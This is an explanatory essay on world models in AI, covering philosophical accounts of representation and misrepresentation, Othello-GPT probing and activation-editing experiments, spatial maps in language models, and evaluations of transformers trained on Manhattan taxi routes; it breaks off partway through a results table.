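# World models in AI: what they represent, how they come to know it, and how they go wrong

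## World models, representation and knowledge: the background

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model of how some environment is arranged and how it changes, often in response to actions. A robot can use one to predict what will happen if it pushes a cup, and a game-playing program can use one to try out moves before making any. Some researchers think that chatbots contain world models too, although nobody set out to build them in. The subject involves both engineering and the old philosophical problem of how a physical thing inside a system can represent something outside it, accurately or inaccurately.

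In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that the brain models the world much as an engineer models a bridge. The engineer can represent the bridge in numbers, calculate whether it will bear a train, and then use the result to build it. The brain would do much the same with patterns of nerve activity. An animal that carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head and react to danger before it arrives.

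Craik used "model" to mean a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea. It adds oscillations of different frequencies, and the sum rises and falls as the tide does at a given place. Craik also recognized that a working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere because it differs from the original. The tide predictor, for example, doesn't account for the effect of a gale on the water level.

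### States, observations and actions

Suppose a toy train runs on a circular track with four stations. Station 1 is red and the other three are grey. A camera on the engine records only the colour of the station where the train is standing, and the driver has two buttons, "forward" and "stay".

The track and the train make up the *environment*. The *state* is the facts about the environment at one moment that determine what can happen next, which here is only the station number. The *observation* is what the model receives, here a colour. The *action* is the button the driver presses, and a *transition* is the change from one state to the next, such as from station 4 round to station 1.

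Suppose the first picture is grey, so the train is at station 2, 3 or 4, with a probability of one third for each. The driver presses "forward" and the camera shows grey again. The train cannot have started at station 4, because it would now be at red, so it is at station 3 or 4 with equal probability. If another "forward" shows grey again, it must be at station 4. The probability distribution over possible states, updated after each step, is called a *belief state*. No single picture contains it, but a model that maintains it can predict that the next "forward" will lead to red.

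*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes this more generally. The next state follows a distribution p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), which depends on the present state and the action, and the observation follows a distribution p(oₜ | sₜ). If the train's wheels slip one time in ten, then "forward" from station 2 leads to station 3 with probability 0.9 and leaves the train where it was with probability 0.1. The whole arrangement is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

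### Kinds of world model, and a quarrel over the word

Some engineers build a world model deliberately, by training a network to predict what comes next and then having a planning program use it. In other cases, people train a system for a different job and later find, or suspect, a world model inside it. This is called an *implicit* world model. The usual candidate is a language model, which is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Texts describe events, actions and consequences, so, as Zhu argues, this task can indirectly teach a network how environments behave. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular network has learned this.

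Purpose-built models differ in what they predict. An observation-space model of the train would predict the next picture pixel by pixel, including shadows and scratches in the paint. A latent-state model would compress the pictures seen so far into a short internal summary, ideally little more than the four probabilities of the belief state, and predict how that summary changes. Yann LeCun, a prominent advocate of the latent approach, holds that predicting pixels wastes capacity on irrelevant detail. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, accepts that perfect pixels are the wrong final goal but defends reconstruction as a way to check what the summary has lost. The toy train suggests that both views have merit, because scratches in the paint are irrelevant unless they are the only thing that distinguishes one grey station from another.

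Models also differ in whether they take actions as an input. A passive model predicts what will come next, while an action-conditioned model predicts what will happen if the driver takes a particular action, such as pressing "stay".

There are many kinds of world model, and people disagree over which deserve the name. Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, describes "world model" as one of the most overloaded terms in AI. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts world models by their output. Renderers produce pixels, simulators produce states and planners produce actions. LeCun has complained that the term is becoming a buzzword, and wants it to mean something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

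Formal definitions from 2026 differ just as much. For Zhu, a world model is any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, require a world model to support "intervention-aware transition queries", or questions about what would happen if someone took a particular action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under limited computing power.

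These definitions classify real systems differently. A video generator that accepts no actions is a world model for Zhu and a renderer for Li, but it seems to fail the test that Chu and colleagues set. A language model that keeps track of a board game passes Zhu's test, although a board game is not the physical world. An earlier and deliberately minimal proposal, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), requires less than Chu and colleagues do. Under it, a network must represent the current state in some nontrivial way but need not simulate the results of actions. Using the term broadly does little harm if one says which parts a given system has, since a network may track the state and have no usable transitions, or the other way round.

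There is also a substantive disagreement about whether a world model should copy reality or only serve the system that uses it. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts a realist view, on which a model should match a structure that exists independently of any observer, with a pragmatist view, on which a good model captures the differences that matter for the system's goals. On the pragmatist view, a bat's model of the world and a bee's may differ without either being more correct. That view seems right about what a model should include, but a model can still be wrong by the standards of the system that uses it, as when a bee looks for flowers on an empty patch of ground.

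### When is an internal state about something?

The *representational content* of an internal state is what the state is about, which determines what would make it accurate or inaccurate. A state *misrepresents* when it stands for something and gets it wrong, which is different from standing for nothing. Shea (2018) argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that misrepresentation matters because it explains failure. Cells in a rat's hippocampus fire according to where the rat is. If they fire for the wrong place, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses its food. The difference between misrepresenting something and not representing it also matters for repairs, because correcting an estimate of position only helps a network that has one.

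Shea reports that there is no agreed account of what gives a state its content. There are four main ideas, and a compass can show where they differ. Someone has left a magnet next to the compass, and the needle has settled 40 degrees east of magnetic north. Does the needle misrepresent north?

One idea is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, in the sense that smoke means fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that smoke cannot mean fire falsely, because if there is no fire, the smoke did not mean one. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict version, a state indicates a fact only if the fact holds and, given the state and suitable background conditions, is certain to hold. By that standard, the needle faultlessly indicates the direction of the local magnetic field. It does not indicate that north lies where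 it points, because north does not lie there, so it misrepresents nothing.

Requiring a state to make what it represents only more probable, rather than certain, does not help much. A compass needle's direction is decent evidence of north, but it is better evidence of the local magnetic field, and better still of "north or a nearby magnet". Any apparent mistake can then be counted as correct by adding its cause to the list of things the state is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

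Another account holds that a state's content depends on its causal role, meaning what it does in a larger system. If a walker lines up a map with the needle, works out that the village is over the left-hand hill, and sets off, every step treats the needle's direction as north. That gives some reason to say that the needle stands for north and is wrong. But its role is hard to specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that theorists often define a causal role by the dispositions a thing actually has, and nothing can fail to have a disposition that it has. This needle is disposed to follow whatever field surrounds it, and it did. Calling that a failure requires a standard for what the needle is supposed to do, which the causal facts do not contain. Shea also worries that if a theory derives content from every link between representations,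 a change anywhere alters the content of everything.

A thing's function gives us the missing standard for error, because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. People make compasses to show north, so a needle that points elsewhere misrepresents where north is. According to teleological theories, a state that nobody designed has the function of doing whatever natural selection, or in some versions learning, preserved it for doing.

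A trait's selection history rarely singles out one function. Dretske's example was a kind of bacterium that contains tiny magnets, which Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) likens to "living compass needles". In Dretske's telling, the magnets lead the bacteria down to sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If a bar magnet is held above them, they swim up and die. The magnets have misrepresented the way to safe water if their function is to indicate it, but there is no error if their function is only to follow the local field. Selection favoured both at once, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Ruth Millikan's remedy is to ask what must be true for the *user* of the signal to succeed in the normal way. Following a field helps a bacterium only if the field leads down, so the magnets do misrepresent when the bar magnet leads it up.

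Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, objects that theories of this family still struggle to allow for states that are wrong in the same way every time. Imagine a compass that a nearby magnet has made point 40 degrees east of north for as long as anyone has used it, and whose users learned to walk well by it. If history fixes its function, its function may now be to point that way, in which case its reading no longer counts as an error. A network whose training data all contain the same fault raises the same problem.

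Another idea, Craik's, is that representation depends on structural resemblance. When the compass housing is rotated a quarter turn, the needle moves a quarter turn against the dial, so relations between readings mirror relations between directions. This remains true when the magnet on the table shifts every bearing by 40 degrees. Resemblance alone therefore cannot establish that the needle is wrong, because the dial's structure fits the landscape equally well whether the letter N stands for north or for a point 40 degrees east of it. Similarly, a photograph of Judy resembles her twin Trudy just as closely, so something besides the likeness must make it a picture of Judy.

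Only function gives a clear yes, and we need something else to specify what the function is. That is a good reason to combine the ideas. Shea combines correlation and structural correspondence with functions that come from evolution or from learning with feedback. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine* finds that Craik had already combined structural similarity with purpose, where the model's purpose is prediction and the brain's is regulation.

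Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, list three conditions for representation in neural networks. A pattern of activations (the numbers that a network computes internally) represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can misrepresent the feature. Carrying information is not enough. They suggest that if block letters were thrown into a pond, a good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. Researchers can test for information with a probe, a small classifier that reads a fact off the activations, and for influence by changing the activations and watching the output. Neither test establishes what would count as a mistake. Because networks are trained, the natural place to look for that standard is the function that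 training rewarded.

### Knowledge and correct prediction

Suppose the compass needle has rusted solid and happens to point north. A walker who trusts it gets the right bearing but doesn't learn from the compass where north is. If the compass had been facing another way, the needle would have stuck to the same spot on the dial and the bearing would have been wrong. Dretske (1983), in *Knowledge and the flow of information*, characterised knowledge as "information-produced belief", and the rusted needle shows why the belief must be produced by information. To count as knowledge, a right answer has to come from a process that would have tracked the facts had they been different.

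A test score does not show how a system produces its answers. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, imagines a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, we know only that 120 entries are correct, and the next may be nonsense. Worden concludes that no one can extrapolate with confidence from a neural network's tests either, because a theory of the network would have to list billions of connection weights. The warning about test scores is sound, but the conclusion goes too far, since researchers who study the insides of networks sometimes find shorter descriptions.

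The deeper problem is *underdetermination*: any finite body of data fits more than one rule. Take the sequence 1, 2, 4. If each number is double the last, the next is 8. If the steps grow by one each time (add 1, add 2, add 3), the next is 7. Both rules fit the data perfectly, and they have plenty of company. Choose any number x you like, and the formula

(n² − n + 2)/2 + (x − 7)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/6

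gives 1, 2 and 4 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and then gives x. More data would help, though it would not finish the job. If the fourth number turns out to be 8, doubling predicts 16 next. The largest number of pieces that successive straight cuts can make of a cake also runs 1, 2, 4, 8, and then it goes to 15.

When the data fit several generalisations, the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others, determines which one it adopts. A program that considers only quadratic formulas will answer 7 to the original puzzle, and one that considers only constant ratios will answer 8. A neural network's bias comes from its architecture and training procedure, and usually nobody has written it down.

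*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* makes the strong claim that the diversity of training data limits how well a system can generalise, while architecture affects only how efficiently the system approaches that limit. Diverse data do eliminate rival rules. But two learners that have seen the same three numbers can give different answers, and at most one of them is right, so the learner's design also affects how well it generalises beyond the data.

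Models can learn different rules that give the same predictions on the training data. In the toy train example, if the driver in the training log always pressed "forward", one model might learn that there is a ring of four stations, while another learns only that every fourth picture is red. Both rules fit the log. When a driver later presses "stay", the counting model predicts red one picture too early. The change from a log without "stay" to a driver who presses it is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those in which people use the model. Such shifts are hard to avoid because the rare failures that matter most for safety may never appear in a fixed set of training data.

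A model that learns only by observing may also fail to predict the effects of actions, and more data of the same kind would not fix this. A barometer falls before a storm, so a low reading is a useful warning, but forcing the needle down does not cause a storm. Air pressure affects both the reading and the weather, and forcing the needle makes the reading independent of the pressure. In symbols, P(storm | low reading) is high, while P(storm | do(low reading)), the probability after someone forces the reading down, is no higher than on any other day. Millière and Buckner describe the theory of causation behind this distinction, developed by James Woodward, in which one thing directly causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. The correlation is enough for a model that only predicts storms, but an agent trying to prevent them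 might use it to justify holding the needle up, which would have no effect on the weather. To learn what actions do, a learner needs either experiments or sound assumptions about what causes what.

How much this matters depends on who relies on the model. Russell Wald, the executive director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argues in Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* that when such a model guides a robot or a vehicle, its errors can injure people as well as misinform them. So there are three questions to ask of any system that may contain a world model:

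1. What do its internal states represent?
2. How far can its training data give it knowledge, and not only correct predictions?
3. What errors follow when people, or the system itself, rely on the model?

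## Othello-GPT: a game board inside a model that saw only moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. Suppose C4 is black, D4 and E4 are white, and F4 is empty. Black may place a disc on F4 because it traps the two white discs between black ones, and Black then turns both over. Lines can run across, down or diagonally, and a move that traps nothing is illegal. A later white move may turn D4 and E4 back to white. A list of moves therefore shows which squares have discs on them, but working out the discs' current colours requires replaying the game.

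In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) gave lists of Othello moves to a neural network and looked for a representation of the board inside it. Their network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer (the kind of network behind chatbots) with eight layers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to. Nothing in its input indicates that C4 is next to D4, or that there is a board at all. The researchers trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games, generated by a program that chose legal moves at random. Random play leaves no strategy to learn, so the best possible prediction spreads the probability evenly over the legal moves.

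On new games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Another copy was trained on championship games, of which the researchers had only about 140,000, and its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time.

A network could score well by memorising games. To test for this, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games. Its error rate was 0.02% on move lists it had never encountered, which rules out recall of whole games. Li and colleagues acknowledge that different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so the network may have encountered some of the test positions in training. But to recognise a position, it would first have to work it out from the moves, which is the ability in question.

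### Reading the board with a probe

As Othello-GPT processes a game, each layer produces a list of 512 activations, x, for each move. A linear probe for square E6 has three sets of weights, one each for "black", "white" and "empty". For each set, w, the probe multiplies every activation by its weight and adds up the results to get a score, w · x. It then picks the state with the highest score. A short program can replay the game to find the true board, and the researchers adjust the probe's weights, leaving the network unchanged, until its output matches that board as often as possible. Then they test the probe on new positions.

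A linear probe works if each state of E6 corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Li and colleagues found that linear probes mostly didn't work. Their error rate never fell below 20% in any layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. (Guessing "empty" every time gives an error rate of 47%. Probes on an untrained network do better because its random weights preserve some information about the moves.) The researchers then tried a nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network that can combine activations in more complicated ways. Its error rate fell to 1.7% in the seventh layer, against about 26% on the untrained network.

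*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a more powerful probe might have computed the board itself rather than found it in the network. The activations carry information about the moves, and a powerful enough probe could use that to replay the game. The same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, which is some evidence against this explanation, but training might only have put the moves in a more convenient form. Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

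### Turning over one disc

Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations and watched what happened to the predictions. One of their examples turns the disc on E6 from white to black:

1. They give the network part of a game and stop the computation after the fourth layer. From the activations at the latest move, the probe reads a board with a white disc on E6.
2. They write down the board they want, which is the same except that E6 is black, and calculate the loss L, a number that measures how far the probe's reading is from it.
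3. They nudge the activations in the direction that reduces the loss, x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where α sets the size of the step, and repeat this several times. It is the usual method for training a network, except that it changes the activations and leaves the weights alone.
4. They run the next layer. That layer also draws on information from before the edit and can turn the disc white again, so they repeat the edit after every layer up to the last.
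5. They compare the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board.

If the edited board has ten legal moves, the error count is the number of illegal moves among the network's ten most probable moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 test cases, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal game can produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised responses to boards that never occur, so whatever it learned about getting from a board to its legal moves applies well beyond its training data.

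*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) retells an analogy from Li. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves and begins to call out legal moves itself. The friends find two kinds of seeds on its perch, laid out like the pieces on their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. It would then be hard to argue that the crow was only repeating sounds.

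### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as "black" or "white". The researchers relabelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. This raised the accuracy of a linear probe from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

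A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × p.

A linear probe can only add multiples of m and p, and no such sum equals their product in all four cases, whereas a nonlinear probe can multiply them. So the suspicion about Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was partly right. The probe was converting ownership into colour, but the network had already done the harder job of working out ownership.

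The new labels also make editing simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", one adds a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without an edit.

Even a score of 99% needs something to compare it with, because part of the board is easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well one can predict the board by knowing who placed each disc and ignoring every flip since. That gets 80% of squares right when the labels are colours. Garg treats this as a floor and asks how much of the remaining room a probe recovers:

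(accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor).

The linear colour probe scores (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30, which is worse than ignoring the flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closes 92% of the gap between its own floor and perfect accuracy, so the activations do contain the effect of the flips. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* would use checks of this general kind to establish that a representation is nontrivial.

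This finding also bears on content. Do the activations represent that E6 is white, or that E6 belongs to the opponent of the player about to move? Anyone who knows whose turn it is can derive either fact from the other, so asking what information the activations carry does not settle the matter. Asking how the network uses them helps more. The rules are the same for both players, so the later layers need to know who owns a disc and can ignore its colour. ("Mine" is only a label here, since the network predicts the moves of both sides.)

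Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a model of gravity with a neuron that encodes the square of the distance between two objects. This could be called a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is itself a quantity in Newton's law. Even the improved probes may impose a structure, because they find a separate direction for every combination of square and owner. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) instead treats squares and owners as distinct concepts and looks for what the directions have in common.

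### A board or a bag of heuristics?

Othello-GPT cannot work out the board in the obvious way, by starting with the four central discs and updating the position after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer has no loop, so updating the board once per layer would take 60 layers for a full game, but the network has only eight.

In 2024, researchers who traced what individual neurons do suggested that the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules that each cover a small part of the board and are usually right. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these neurons. If the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is sensible because the opponent may well have played A4 to trap discs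 along that row. But if A4 trapped discs only along a line running down the board, B4 and C4 keep their owners, and some other part of the network has to correct the error.

Some neurons in later layers respond to disc patterns that make a particular move legal. Singh and colleagues searched for these neurons automatically by fitting a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how strongly each neuron would fire. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons they examined in layer 5, a tree with at most four questions in a row accounted for more than 70% of the variation in firing.

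They then switched off the neurons that responded to one pattern. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move that the pattern made legal dropped below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in only 0.76% of cases. The tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what the trees describe. But in more than nine cases out of ten, the move kept at least 1% of its original probability, so the rules are far from the whole mechanism. Singh and colleagues also mention "flip" circuits, found in other work, that do not follow local rules.

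Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, argue that the evidence that language models learn to represent the board is stronger than before. They trained seven models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. With the full set of random games, each model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, which can pick up spurious correlations, so they compared the models with one another. They learned a mapping from one model's activations to another's and measured how closely the two then matched. Similarity scores ranged from 69% to 97%.

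This comparison seems weaker evidence than the researchers take it to be. It used models trained on only 20,000 games, and after training on that many random games, the models still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. Networks that had learned the same rules of thumb from the same data would also resemble one another. The study does establish that more than one architecture can achieve near-perfect legal play. But when the models had to generate two moves in a row, even those trained on the full set of random games made errors 3% to 6% of the time.

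The two sides are partly answering different questions. "Board" describes what the activations represent, and "bag of heuristics" describes how the network computes it. Many local rules can together produce a representation of the whole board. But the method affects reliability, because a program that replays the game gets every position right, while a collection of local rules can fail when an unusual position makes several of them conflict.

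### What would count as a mistake?

On most accounts of content, there is some evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board. Its activations carry information about the board, and editing them changes its predictions to fit the edited board. But a network can carry this information without using it. Singh and colleagues cite work by Hazineh and others that found a linearly readable board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Millière and Buckner report from the same work that shallow networks do not use it to choose moves.

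Othello-GPT's representation of the squares also somewhat resembles the board's layout. Beckmann and Queloz flattened the directions that linear probes had found for the squares into two dimensions. The result looks like a slightly distorted board, with neighbouring squares next to each other. They are cautious about this finding because probes of an untrained network also give a jumbled grid, and because they did not test whether Othello-GPT uses the layout.

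Resemblance alone does not determine which square each token refers to. If one swaps the rows and columns, so that C5 becomes E3, every legal game turns into another legal game. A network therefore could not work out from the move lists which of the two boards the players meant. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) settles this with "bridge principles", which include the convention that links each token to a particular square. The network can predict legal moves equally well under either reading.

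None of this yet provides a standard for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which also uses Othello-GPT as a case study, points out that Dretske's strict notion of information cannot supply one. Beckmann and Queloz appeal instead to the functions that internal states acquire in training. Training kept Othello-GPT's board directions because they helped to predict legal moves, and they help reliably only when the activations along them match the position in the game. The activations therefore misrepresent E6 if they mark it as "mine" when the moves so far make it "yours".

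Li and colleagues' edit produces this kind of error on purpose. The moves played so far make E6 white, but the edited activations represent it as black, and the network predicts moves that would be legal if E6 were black. The misrepresentation explains the failure, as it did for the rat that set off in the wrong direction.

Errors that arise without intervention are harder to classify. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. The probes also become less accurate late in the game. The researchers suggest that as the board fills up, simpler cues may be enough to find the legal moves, so the network may not compute the full board and may leave some squares unrepresented. Alternatively, it may compute the full board but misrepresent some squares. Editing the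 board in the second half of the game still works, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the network continues to use the board at that stage.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, examined the illegal moves. Some land on an occupied square, some trap no discs, and some would be legal if it were the other player's turn. Othello-GPT gives illegal moves more total probability as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% by move 58, even though its top choice is almost always legal. We could tell the two explanations apart by checking whether the illegal moves are legal on the board that the probe reads. If they are, the network is applying the rules correctly to a wrong board.

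Some philosophers would drop the requirement that a representation be able to go wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so tests for representation need not include this requirement. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the requirement redundant for its own purposes. It seems worth keeping for Othello-GPT, because a model that represents the board incorrectly needs a different repair from one that doesn't represent it at all.

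Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three grades of understanding. In *conceptual* understanding, a system connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "the orange bridge in San Francisco". In *state-of-the-world* understanding, it represents facts about the world and, in the more demanding version, tracks them as they change. In *principled* understanding, it has a compact rule that unifies many facts.

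They place Othello-GPT in the more demanding version of the middle grade. That seems right for the network trained on random games. If the bag-of-heuristics account is also right, that network falls short of the highest grade, because it would track the effects of flipping without one general rule for it. The network trained on championship games may not reach even the middle grade. According to Cao and colleagues, sequence-based tests by Vafa and others showed that such a model can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board.

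### From game transcripts to ordinary text

Othello is a favourable case because the moves determine the board exactly, the rules never change, and a program can produce as many varied games as anyone wants. Ordinary text omits most of the world and contains errors about it. Millière and Buckner name two conditions, neither of them guaranteed, for a language model to acquire a world model from text: the text must contain enough information, and the pressure to predict the next token must be strong enough to make the model learn more than shortcuts.

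The best-known early evidence came from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They fed place names to Meta's language model Llama-2 and trained linear probes to predict the places' coordinates from its activations. They did the same with dates. The probes were accurate enough to suggest that the model contained a map of the world and a timeline of history.

Garg checked how much of the map one could get from spelling. Places with similar names often lie near each other (many names ending in "-stan" are in Central Asia), so short strings of letters are a clue to location. On their own, they account for 61% of the variation in coordinates for places around the world and 46% for places in the United States. The published probes account for 63% to 77% of the variation that the letters leave unexplained, so the evidence for these two maps holds up. For places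 in New York City, the letters account for 33% of the variation, and the probes for 22% in a smaller version of Llama-2 and 36% in a larger one. These results give no good reason to think that Llama-2 has a street map of the city. The names often contain a borough or a number, which may be all that the probes picked up.

Where do the larger maps come from? *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces them to regularities in how often words occur together. Take the months. Suppose that how often two months appear near each other depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that March goes with April as often as October goes with November. If one puts these frequencies in a twelve-by-twelve table, each row is the row above shifted by one place. The main patterns in any such table are sine and cosine waves, and plotting each month by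 its position on one sine and one cosine wave of the same frequency,

(cos 2πk/12, sin 2πk/12) for k = 1, …, 12,

arranges the twelve months in a circle. The paper proves its results for word embeddings, which are simple models that give each word a fixed list of numbers, and finds that the predictions carry over to larger language models.

The maps still contain real information about geography, since words for nearby places occur together partly because the places are near each other. But if a word embedding can have a map, then a map is modest evidence for the kind of world model that matters for Othello. A city's location stays fixed while the model reads, whereas Othello-GPT had to represent a board position that changed with every token.

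Better comparisons come from texts in which things change or move. Millière and Buckner describe a 2021 study by Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas, who further trained language models on instructions for pouring coloured liquids in and out of beakers. They wrote two passages, each describing a different beaker being emptied, and spliced together the activations from both, so that the result should represent both beakers as empty. The model's next instructions were consistent with two empty beakers more often than before, though not always.

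*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) ran a similar experiment on the positions of objects. It identified three directions in a model's activations that corresponded to the dimensions of space, and shifted the activations along them. For the relation "above", the model's answer changed as predicted in all 100 trials.

In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), linear probes accounted for at most 37% to 40% of the variation in the spatial quantities that the tasks depended on, whereas probes of Othello-GPT recovered nearly the whole board. Replacing activations in the middle layers reliably shifted the models' answers, so the models were using the spatial information. But the representations were "conditional, fragmented, and weakly integrated into decision-making". They appeared when the format and wording of a task made the spatial structure accessible,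 and did not persist from one task to another. Testing such a model on directions written as a list therefore gives rather little evidence of how it will handle the same route told as a story.

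## Manhattan taxi routes: good directions from an incoherent map

A list of a taxi's turns contains information about the streets, much as a list of Othello moves contains information about the board. Given enough rides that go "north, east, east" from known corners, one could work out which corners connect. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers trained on such lists would learn the street map of Manhattan. The networks gave excellent directions, but some failed as soon as a taxi left the expected route, and the maps that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' output looked little like Manhattan.

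The true map in the study has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. A ride in the training data is a line of tokens that gives the origin, the destination, every turn, and a marker for the end. The researchers made three datasets:

- *Shortest paths*: 2.9 million rides. The researchers took the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides from 2014 and calculated the shortest route between them.
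- *Noisy shortest paths*: 31 million rides. They did the same after lengthening the streets at random, as traffic might.
- *Random walks*: 91 million rides. Each starts anywhere and takes random turns, and its "destination" is wherever it stops.

### Why a legal next turn proves little

A *finite automaton* is a system with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for which steps are possible in each state and where they lead. A taxi ride fits this description. Its state is the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million possible states. The step "north" takes the taxi to the next intersection north, or is illegal if no street leads that way.

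Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole automaton if, after every possible route, it allows exactly the legal next steps. But a model's next step can be legal nearly every time without the model having nearly recovered the automaton. Their counterexample is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column.

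Now take a program that ignores the game and picks a column at random. A column has 1,001 possible heights, from 0 to 1,000 discs, and is full at only one of them. The share of states in which no column is full is therefore

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993.

Every move is legal in those states, so the program outputs a legal move in over 99% of states even though it has no information about the board.

A better test comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that for any two states that really differ, some series of steps is legal from one and illegal from the other. That series may be long, in which case testing only the next step will miss the difference.

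A smaller version of the game has two columns with room for three discs each. After the moves 1, 2, each column has one disc. After 1, 1, column 1 has two discs and column 2 has none. Both columns are open in both positions, so the same next moves are legal. But the two positions differ in which longer continuations are legal. Playing 1, 1 is legal from the first position, while from the second it would put a fourth disc in column 1.

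Vafa and colleagues' *distinction* measure uses pairs like this one, where two lists of moves lead to different states. Six minimal continuations are legal after 1, 2 but not after 1, 1 (1-1, 1-2-1, 2-1-1, 1-2-2-1, 2-1-2-1 and 2-2-1-1). If a model allows three of these after 1, 2 but not after 1, 1, its recall is 3/6 = 0.5. If it allows four continuations after 1, 2 but not after 1, 1, and only three of them really distinguish the positions, its precision is 3/4 = 0.75.

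The *compression* measure uses two lists that lead to the same state, such as "1, 2" and "2, 1". A model should allow the same continuations after both. Neither this measure nor distinction recall is much use alone. The random program, for example, passes the compression test perfectly because it allows every continuation after every list, but its distinction recall is zero.

Networks give every token at least a tiny probability, so the researchers counted a continuation as allowed only if every token in it had a probability above 1%. For the compression test, they sampled 30 continuations allowed after one route and checked whether the network also allowed them after the other. If it disallowed even one, it failed the test.

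### Results by training set

| Training data | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

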